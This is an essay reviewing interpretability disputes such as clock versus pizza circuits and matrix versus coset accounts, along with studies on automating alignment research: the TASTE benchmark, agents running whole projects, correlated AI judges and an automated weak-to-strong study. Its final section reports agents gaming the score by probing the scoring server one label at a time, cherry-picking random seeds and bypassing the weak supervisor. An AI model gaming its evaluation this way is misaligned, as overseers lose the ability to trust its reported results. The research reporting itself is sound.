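With one wave, 7 scores barely higher than 6 and 8, but with two, it scores twice as high as any other answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of different waves a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, when n = 59, five random waves are enough to give at least a 90% probability that the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of its own score. When n = 590, seven are enough.

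The common algorithm is therefore to choose a few waves, have neurons respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer, and add up the results. Clock and pizza become two ways of carrying it out. In both kinds of network, and in networks without attention, most first-layer neurons follow the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same number of cycles. Renumbering the inputs so that each wave had a single cycle made neurons from the different networks look alike. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy in networks of up to four layers, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated wave.

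McCracken and colleagues treat the conflict as one between levels of detail. Their template covers both the clock and pizza algorithms by leaving out the step where the two differ, so it can't predict that a pizza network will do poorly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The template is also hard to refute, because by their own theorem any first-layer neuron that follows such waves responds to approximate cosets. Much of the evidence for the template is therefore evidence that neurons follow waves.

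In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that the clock networks were actually pizza networks. They downloaded a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and analyzed all the first-layer neurons that shared one wave as a group. Across all 3,481 pairs of numbers, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs. The points filled a disc, as averages of two points on a circle would, whereas adding angles would have put them on the edge. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Networks that received the two numbers separately produced a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface on which each point records both numbers. The disc is a flattened version of this torus.

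On this reading the conflict came from an error, and the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". That is probably too strong. The theorem that excludes the clock assumes that every neuron follows the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which already rules out multiplying the inputs. The case against the clock therefore depends on how well that assumption fits, and the study's appendix reports that some neurons in the supposed clock networks also contain a term for the sum of the angles. The two designs also still differ strongly on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input. The networks seem to be mostly pizza with some clock mixed in. Much the same team wrote both 2025 papers, so the later one is not independent support for the common template.

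### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and one shuffle followed by another always has the same effect as a single shuffle from the 120. Mathematicians call a set with this kind of rule for combining its members a group. The numbers on a clock face also form a group under addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine shuffles and concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A representation ρ assigns every shuffle a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for shuffles a and b, multiplies them and scores each candidate c by

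score = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)),

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

Applied to a clock face, this is the same as the clock algorithm. The matrices are rotations, and the formula gives 2cos(30° × (a + b − c)), which is twice the clock score. Checking the match takes a few lines of algebra once somebody has noticed that the sines and cosines in the clock account are the entries of a rotation matrix.

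For the shuffles, Chughtai and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. Two patterns predicted by the formula explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's scores, and the network's errors on new examples shrank when the researchers kept only those two patterns. Removing the parts that were important according to the account ruined the network's performance.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network on the same task. They found cosets and no matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. One coset is the set of all shuffles that put card 1 in place 5. A combined shuffle belongs to it if the place where the first shuffle puts card 1 is the place from which the second shuffle fills place 5. A neuron can check this by giving each place a number and subtracting one shuffle's number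 from the other's, which gives zero when the places match. With 25 such checks, one for each pairing of card and place, the network can identify the combined shuffle.

A neuron in these networks outputs zero whenever its total is negative, so it misses some mismatches that other neurons must detect. If the coset account is right, letting neurons output the absolute value of the total should reduce the networks' error. Stander and colleagues tried this, and the already small error fell further, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They also showed that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset account equally well. For instance, the number of cosets two shuffles share correlates with the matrix formula. They write that explaining why the two teams had reached different conclusions took "extensive effort".

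Chughtai and colleagues now appeared to have made an error. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, argued that both teams had described single neurons correctly and that neither had explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain the multiplication itself, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would make a network perform badly.

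Their own account is easiest to picture with four cards. Each shuffle of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that swaps its corners. The matrices of the first account carry out these movements, and all the shuffles that send one corner to the same place form a coset, as in the second account. For five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Every neuron belongs to a pair of corners, b and b′, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. The circuit's score for candidate z, given shuffles x and y, is

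score = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)v − vᵀρ(y)b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners, v is a fixed vector and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Because the shuffles only swap the corners around, relabelling the corners shows that the score depends only on how z differs from the right answer. If the circuit gets one pair of shuffles right, it therefore gets all 14,400 right.

Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one of the shuffles has this form exactly when it has both properties the earlier teams reported. The new account also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs 5 corners and so at least 25 neurons, while the rare one needs 10 corners and 100 neurons.

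### Turning an explanation into a proof

An account that sounds more complete may still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues tested theirs by using it to prove how accurate a network is. Running a small network on every input always gives its accuracy. A program that uses a correct explanation well should guarantee nearly the same accuracy with less computation. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can weaken it but not make it false.

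The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry between shuffles, it needs to run this network only once to find the margin by which the right answer outscores the others. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also give the right answer.

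On 100 networks trained on shuffles of five cards, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds. The proof's advantage should grow with the number of shuffles, because the work increases with the square of that number for the proof and with the cube for brute force. The coset explanation yielded no guarantee for any of the networks, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful one from the matrix explanation either.

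Their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Ten more fitted the account but got weaker guarantees. The remaining 45 did not fit, and the program could guarantee essentially nothing about them, although they all solved the task. In some of these networks, the vector v varied between neurons when it should have been constant. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of corners. All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams had found in single neurons, so further studies of single neurons could have kept confirming those properties without revealing the difference between the networks.

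The test is better at confirming an explanation than at refuting one. A weak guarantee may only mean that somebody translated the explanation into a proof poorly, as may have happened with the coset account. The usual alternative is to intervene on the network and check that it responds as predicted, but a wrong explanation can pass this check. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not explain and got results in the same direction, so the original results were weak evidence for cosets.

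Agents could easily divide up the running of such proofs on many networks or rival explanations. Writing a proof method for a new kind of explanation takes more thought, though separate agents could do that for separate explanations. It is less clear that the method could work on large language models. Accuracy is exactly defined and the symmetry is known in advance for a network with 14,400 possible inputs, but neither is true for most of what a language model does.

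### Where the reconciling ideas came from

The link between the clock and rotation matrices may have been easy to find because Nanda had worked on both papers. That fits the suggestion that a single reader sometimes needs to know both findings, but an agent with the two papers in its context would also have had both.

Wu and colleagues' paper gives an unusually specific account of who did what in the shuffle case. Louis Jaburi started the project and suggested experiments, and Wilson Wu ran most of them. Jacob Drori pushed the team to study the structure of the neurons' weights, predicted that the vectors he saw there would behave like the corners, and noticed that the two corners in each pair varied independently. This last observation led to the sum over all pairs. So the team reconciled the explanations through a series of guesses about weights that anyone could have examined from the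 start, because the networks were easy to train and both earlier teams had used the same design.

More studies like the existing ones would probably not have produced it, since those looked for properties of one neuron at a time. More teams looking at relations between neurons might have. A network in the coset study had 128 neurons in its middle layer, which makes 8,128 pairs, and agents could compare them all at once. But the pattern covers 25 or more neurons, and pairwise comparisons would show it only to someone who had some idea of what to look for. In modular addition, too, researchers described single neurons before they described how neurons combine. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) credits earlier work with identifying neurons that follow one wave, and sets out to measure how they produce a global mechanism.

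McCracken and colleagues describe a longer chain of steps. They began with the idea that networks would learn the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem when the total splits into suitable factors. Early results supported this, but then they found that networks often learned only one wave that fitted an exact coset, alongside others that fitted none. They compared the two groups of neurons, found no meaningful difference and concluded that exact cosets were a special case of something looser. Extra workers could have shared the work of training networks and comparing neurons, but they could not have done all the steps at once because each depended on the one before.

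The choice of total also mattered. Earlier studies had mostly used primes such as 59 and 113, for which exact cosets can't appear, so even a thousand more studies with prime totals would have missed the clue. A few studies with totals such as 66 could have found it, so the variety of the parallel studies probably mattered more here than their number.

About twenty months separate the matrix paper from its reconciliation with cosets, but that doesn't show how long the serial work took. The gap includes the time before anyone took up the problem, and the papers don't record how many hours the decisive steps required. The reconciliation may not have needed both earlier papers, because a team could have found the corners directly from the weights.

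After a reconciliation is published, other researchers still need to learn about it. Seven months after Wu and colleagues argued that both teams had been right about single neurons, McCracken and colleagues described the coset result as refuting the universality of the matrix account. A shared index of claims and later corrections would help, and agents could keep it up to date because that doesn't require new ideas.

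### Conflicts with no single answer

These efforts all rely on the assumption that better analysis will reconcile the accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards of interpretability allow only one explanation. They counted two explanations as conflicting only if they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way but proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition excludes harmless differences in level of detail.

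One study used networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is.

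The researchers first searched for circuits, defined here as parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then found an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they started from the algorithm. They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different matches in total.

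As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network then had fewer neurons to spare. Language models perform many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous, but they are also vastly larger. A network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

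The totals probably exaggerate how much a laboratory would have to reconcile. Many of the explanations differ only in where they place a step, and a network with spare neurons will contain many parts that could do the job alone. A part may be able to compute XOR by itself without the full network relying on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. The proofs for the shuffle networks are strict in a similar way, since anything the explanation misses weakens the guarantee. Standards like these should eliminate many candidates, though nobody has shown that they would leave only one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments.

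Agents can search for rival explanations almost entirely in parallel, which leaves more explanations to reconcile. If ten unresolved conflicts each have two possible answers, there are 1,024 combined accounts of the model. Agents could look for experiments that distinguish these accounts, but if every test would give the same result whichever account is true, repeating the tests won't help.

How to resolve the conflict then depends on the laboratory's purpose. If it only needs to predict the network's outputs on familiar inputs, any explanation that has passed the tests will do. If it wants to remove a behaviour, it needs to know about as many of the 85 circuits as it can rather than choose between them, because disabling one might leave another that still works. Somebody has to decide on the purpose, but that takes little time and can settle many conflicts at once.

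## Choosing what to investigate, and the taste it takes

A laboratory that knows why it wants an explanation still has to decide which parts of the model to study and which experiments to run. Cheap agents make this harder in one respect, because they can propose far more experiments than anyone can pay for. Suppose a thousand agents each propose ten experiments, and each experiment needs $20 of computing. Running them all would cost $200,000. A laboratory with $10,000 can run only 500, so it has to discard 95% of the proposals before it has any results to judge them by.

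Even with unlimited money, running every experiment at once would be wasteful, because each result changes which questions are worth asking next. For example, if suppressing the features for the last digit doesn't affect a model's sums, there is much less reason to run fifty planned experiments on how those features combine.

### Four parts of research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge in advance what will be worth the effort. It includes the skills of proposing questions, ranking proposals, noticing surprising results and deciding when to stop.

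In the work on card-shuffling networks, Jacob Drori pushed his team to study the structure of the neurons' weights, which proved to be a fruitful question.

Ranking approaches matters when several look reasonable and a team has time for only one. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gives the example of a model's "persona", which a researcher could define as a state the model keeps returning to, a hidden factor behind many behaviours or a cluster of similar activations. Each definition leads to different experiments, and the team has to guess which one captures what it cares about.

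McCracken and colleagues were surprised to find that some waves in their modular addition networks fitted no exact coset. They investigated these misfits, which they could have dismissed as the result of imperfect training. An agent with the same data but no expectation about cosets would not have found them surprising.

It is hard to know when to stop investigating. The clock formula fitted the pizza networks well enough that a researcher could have stopped there and published the wrong algorithm. But a team that investigates every unexplained per cent will never finish, and there is no general rule for telling which remainder points to a different mechanism.

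### Learning taste from feedback

Interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda both treat taste as something people can practise. Olah's exercises include writing down research ideas and asking a mentor to rate them, because testing the ideas by doing the projects takes so long. Nanda compares developing taste to training a neural network on examples. Researchers quickly learn which small experiments are informative because they get an answer within hours or days, but they learn slowly how to choose a whole project.

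Taste may depend a great deal on how much feedback a researcher has had. Someone who finishes three projects a year has seen only 15 outcomes after five years, and rarely learns what the rejected projects would have found. Agents could get much more feedback on small choices. An agent could guess whether suppressing some features will change a model's answer, check within minutes, and repeat this thousands of times.

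It is harder to check automatically whether a question was worth asking, so that feedback has to come from people. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people have a good record of evaluating empirical work, which resembles ordinary science, but have less basis for judging conceptual work. Most interpretability work is empirical, which should help, but deciding what counts as an explanation is conceptual, and so is some of the work of reconciling rival accounts.

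### The TASTE benchmark

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models rank AI safety research proposals. Its benchmark asks a model which of two proposals an experienced researcher preferred.

To get the proposals, the team started with 93 that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and inferred questions that might have prompted it. One question was what research would help when defences score well in tests but fail against new kinds of attack. The team added some questions of its own and kept 45 in total. For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals in 20 batches of four, and a second instance of Opus 4.6 graded them and kept the best of each batch. An agent then picked three of those 20, aiming for variety and for resemblance to the human proposals.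 After some polishing, this gave 135 short proposals.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after the discussion, had strong confidence in judging both and scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they capped each proposal at ten appearances, which cut the set to 92.

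To estimate how well people would do, the team compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had judged the same proposals but discussed them in a different pair. The answers and scores agreed 77% of the time. The filter didn't use these other researchers' scores, so the agreement isn't an automatic result of how the team chose the pairs.

The team tested 19 models in two ways. In the main test, each model predicted a particular researcher's preference. In a variation, it gave its own opinion. Random guessing would score 50%.

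| Model | Predicting the researcher | Giving its own opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 45% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models available at the time, but both scored close to chance on the main test. Haiku 4.5, a small model released nine months before Opus 5, did better. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on this test.

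### How much weight the scores can bear

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Someone guessing at random would get 60% or more about one time in 25, so at least one of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. The 19 models averaged 52%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, and rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time, which is some evidence that its score wasn't luck. But the order of the models means very little. Opus 5 gained 11 points just from being asked for its own opinion.

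The gap between models (60%) and people (77%) is also less certain than it looks, because four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and human agreement fell to about 70%.

Part of the gap may arise because models don't follow instructions. Under the rubric, judges should not dwell on how well a proposal answers its question, since all of them answer it well enough. Models dwelt on this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. On the 18 pairs of this kind, Fable 5 scored 31% with the question shown and 47% with it hidden. On the 74 pairs from different questions, it scored 69% with the questions shown and 61% with them hidden. Better instructions might therefore recover some of the lost points, but hiding the question only raised the model to about chance on the 18 pairs.

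Five models also judged which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. Their novelty judgments matched the researchers' preferences moderately well, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, but were almost unrelated to the models' own preferences. The models' preferences followed their importance judgments, which barely matched the researchers' preferences. So the models could recognise a quality that went with the researchers' choices but gave it little weight. That seems easier to correct by training than an inability to recognise it.

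Some models did better when given examples of the researchers' earlier judgements, and Kimi K3 reached 66% with both the examples and the rubric. Baig and colleagues read the models' reasons and found many simple rules in them, such as which techniques a given researcher tended to like. A model can raise its score by following such rules without getting better at judging research.

The researchers' own taste was unreliable. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, counting judgements at every level of confidence. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for judgements made with strong confidence after a discussion, at 68%, and it rose further when the scores were at least two points apart. The 77% therefore describes cases where an experienced person saw a clear difference. On a typical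 pair of these proposals, a model that guessed would agree with a researcher almost as often as another researcher would.

An analysis of 129 disagreements gives some idea of why. In 23% of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they differed over how much importance, novelty or ease should count, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle disagreements about facts, and careful reading would prevent the misreadings. Disagreements about how much each quality should count may have no correct answer, even if everyone has excellent taste.

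Agreement also doesn't prove that the researchers were right. Nobody carried out the 50 proposals to see which ones produced useful results, and one researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs. A model that copied its supervisors' taste perfectly would also copy their mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that many tasks in safety research are hard for people to supervise, so agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments.

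This evidence bears only indirectly on interpretability, because the original proposals were about controlling untrusted models, building deliberately misaligned models to study, and supervising models more capable than people. Each fellowship project gives two people four months and $15,000 a month each for compute, a total of $120,000, so choosing the worse of two proposals is expensive. But a laboratory deciding which of two features to suppress next can often try both.

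### Agents with a whole project to run

Ranking written proposals is only a small part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the rest by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and having them write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. Since the original findings weren't public, the agents couldn't look them up or remember them.

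One question, which is close to interpretability, is whether researchers can break a model's persona into separate traits, measure them, and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other is how to detect that a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data when nobody yet knows the right answers.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model usage and separate credit for experiments. It reviewed the literature, fixed problems with its rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Before the results came in, nine of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

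The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small sets of data that they had made up or picked by hand, and gave up on the hypotheses when the tests failed.

The agent considered six approaches to the question about tables and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It never tried a new approach after that, and wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model offers no advantage for detecting the problem. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

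The agent studying personas made a different mistake. It planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. A quick test of one method gave some encouraging results, so it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. David Africa, who reviewed the agent's paper, found the choice of traits unprincipled and thought the main measure might be circular.

Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper itself, and across fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It made many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have collected better data or started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

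Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. We therefore can't conclude that AI systems can already judge research and only fail to act on their judgements. The near-chance scores on *TASTE* are another reason to doubt it.

The agents' proposals were therefore better than their decisions about when to stop. They dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests and kept revising unpromising papers after repeated rejections. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better on the question about tables, though it managed its money in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days. Most of that went on trying different hypotheses, which left little for testing its best candidate. It did find a dataset in which the change over time was real.

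Two papers and five runs, including two early trials, are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The task also required a paper, so an agent with nothing good to report had to report a negative result. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They also disagree with some of their co-authors about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get stuck on one view.

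Preventing the failures might not take much human time. A supervisor could have told the agent on the first evening that six quick tests weren't enough, and sent it back to look for better data. This wasn't tested in the study, but it would be a useful next experiment. If a few minutes of advice a day turned a rejected paper into an acceptable one, a laboratory would need only a little time from someone with taste.

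### Will judgement remain the bottleneck?

In March, before those results, Africa argued that judgement was the main limit on automating safety research. He sorted the work into four categories by how well specified it is, how easily people can check it, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields it draws on.

| Kind of work | Example | What Africa expects |
|---|---|---|
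| Carrying out a clear specification | Training a sparse autoencoder on a given layer | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended work within one field | Finding what a feature or circuit represents | Steady progress, with no barrier in sight |
| Making a vague concern precise | Choosing a definition of "persona" | Perhaps twice as fast with AI help, but no large change within 18 months |
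| Strategic judgement | Combining different evidence about whether to trust a model | Probably the last to be automated |

Synthesis in interpretability falls into the last three rows, so Africa's view doesn't imply that all of it will stay slow. His forecast covers only the 18 months to September 2027, so it isn't a claim about a permanent limit.

He calls the quantitative evidence on making vague concerns precise "Thin!" and asks readers for better tests. On strategic judgement, he relies mostly on the absence of claims of success, even from optimists about automation. He also allows that taste may be a kind of search that only feels like intuition to people, in which case better reasoning could suddenly bring it within reach. The persona study offers him some support, but he co-authored it and was one of its reviewers, so the two sources aren't independent.

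Jan Leike of Anthropic is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that an automated researcher as good as a human one is in sight, and that Anthropic's models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet have passed the brainstorming interview his team gives job candidates. That fits the finding that agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, but a brainstorming interview doesn't test whether a candidate knows when to abandon an idea.

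He doesn't claim that models have acquired taste. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks with no clear measure of success and, he says, made little progress. But he argues that this may not matter much, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas, they could train models on examples of good taste, and agents could try many things and keep the best. He also says that decisions that need taste take up "only a very small fraction" of his team's research time. In an April post on X, though, Leike (2026) said that most alignment research isn't clear-cut and "requires research taste when evaluating".

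Leike can be right that taste takes little time now and Africa can still be right that it will hold up the work later, for the reason Amdahl gave. Suppose decisions about what to do take 2% of a team's time, and agents do everything else instantly. If nobody can speed up or share those decisions, the project can go at most 50 times faster, and by then people are spending all their time on them. Leike and Africa disagree more directly about whether training and trial and error can replace taste.

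Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, replied to Leike that an agent uses judgement whenever it decides what to plot or which pattern looks interesting enough to report, so nobody could check that judgement as a separate step. Leike answered that most of these small decisions don't matter much. Some clearly do, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study went wrong partly because of routine choices of data.

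If Pfau is right, people may have to check many decisions, but different people could check different projects at the same time. The checking has to be serial only within a project, because the agent can't sensibly choose its next experiment until someone has judged the last one.

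## Whether many copies can make up for missing taste

If people with good judgement are scarce, a laboratory could try to replace them with many copies of one model. The bottleneck argument includes two separate objections to this. The first is that a single copy lacks taste. The near-chance scores on *TASTE* support this, though the agents' reasonable first hypotheses partly contradict it. The second is that adding copies doesn't help. This could be false even if every copy has poor taste, because judges who make different mistakes can correct one another, and researchers who try enough different things may find a good idea that none of them would have chosen in advance.

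### How many judges a thousand copies are worth

Suppose n judges rate the same proposal and a laboratory averages their ratings. If each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, then the error of the average has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With independent judges, it would be v divided by the number of judges. The n correlated judges are therefore worth this many independent ones:

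effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between judges' errors is r = 0.5, a thousand copies count as 1,000/500.5, or about two, independent judges. Adding more copies can't raise the effective number above 1/r. This is Amdahl's formula with r in place of the serial fraction. Averaging doesn't remove the error that all the judges share, just as adding processors doesn't shorten the serial part of a program.

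In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation with independent judges that had the same error rates, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. More elaborate weighting methods closed at most 11% of this gap, even when Kohli gave those methods the right answers.

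The effective number of independent judges describes how much a panel's average would vary, and it can make the panel look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model compares pairs of proposals. On 60% of the pairs, each copy has an 80% chance of choosing the better proposal, and on the other 40% it has a 30% chance. One copy is then right 60% of the time, which is about the best score on *TASTE*. If a thousand copies vote, the majority will nearly always be right on the first kind of pair and wrong on the second, so the vote is also right about 60% of the time. The correlation between copies is 0.25, so the effective number is about four, yet the vote is no more accurate than a single copy. Voting makes the panel give the model's usual answer more consistently, which improves accuracy only on pairs where that answer is right.

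### What makes judges differ

Rewording the question does little to make judges more independent. Kohli tried three prompts, two levels of randomness in the answers, and step-by-step reasoning, and the panel remained worth about two independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had five small open models, each with two styles of prompt, decide which of two responses was better. Judges with the same style of prompt were no more correlated than judges with different styles, and the ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second seed to the panel raised its effective number of judges by only 0.11.

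Using different models generally helps more than using copies of one model. *SynthAVE* (2026), which covers labelling products for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel still outperformed each of its members.

The strongest models, however, make many of the same mistakes whichever company trains them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the dataset. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, so if even a few per cent of the official answers are wrong, those would account for a large share of the models' apparent mistakes. The researchers tested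 the effect of wrong official answers and found it small, but they ran that test on the panel of weaker models, which make far more mistakes of their own.

Adding the five weaker models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models shared few errors. But the mixed panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. The mixed panel did better on a second dataset, about safety, where it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0%. A laboratory therefore can't choose a panel by its effective number alone. It also needs cases with known answers to check whether the extra judges improve the verdict.

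These judges all saw the same material. Giving copies different information or tools would probably make their judgments more independent than giving them different prompts does, because their errors would have different causes. One copy could judge a hypothesis about a model from the model's training data, another from its activations, and a third after running a small experiment. If an error in the activations misled the second copy, the other two might still notice.

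### Nine copies with a score to improve

When copies search for an idea instead of voting on one, a single success can be enough. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The aim is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

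(method's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak model's accuracy).

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%, a method that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap.

The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Each copy of Claude had its own workspace and could post to a shared forum, exchange code with the others and send predictions to a server that returned a score. In five days and 800 cumulative hours, the copies recovered 97%, for about $18,000. One of their methods used an idea that Wen and colleagues call "alien". It kept only the training examples whose weak labels best fitted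 the way the strong model already grouped similar examples, and it recovered 75% of the gap.

The comparison favours the agents because two people working eight hours a day have only 112 hours in a week, and these two were tuning existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The result still shows that making many attempts can achieve a lot when each one is scored.

The copies also did better when each was given a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the copies soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own predictions. They made slower progress and ended at a little under three times the human score. So instructions produced useful variety here, although different prompts did little for the panels of judges. A likely reason is that a direction changes which experiments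 a copy runs and therefore what it learns, whereas a judge with a new prompt still sees the same evidence.

More detailed guidance made results worse. In development runs, the researchers had Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance, and progress was much worse. The list mostly covered a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, because they couldn't stop to run a quick test of a doubtful assumption.

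The methods worked less well elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the study, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on a set of maths problems and 47% on a set of coding problems. Another recovered 75% on maths but made the results on coding worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved results by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. This is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at scale, because the researchers tried only one idea and suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences caused the poor result. But they did conclude that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work on.

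The agents also tried to game the score. On maths, one ignored the weak model after noticing that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the run that happened to score highest. Some changed their prediction for one test example at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

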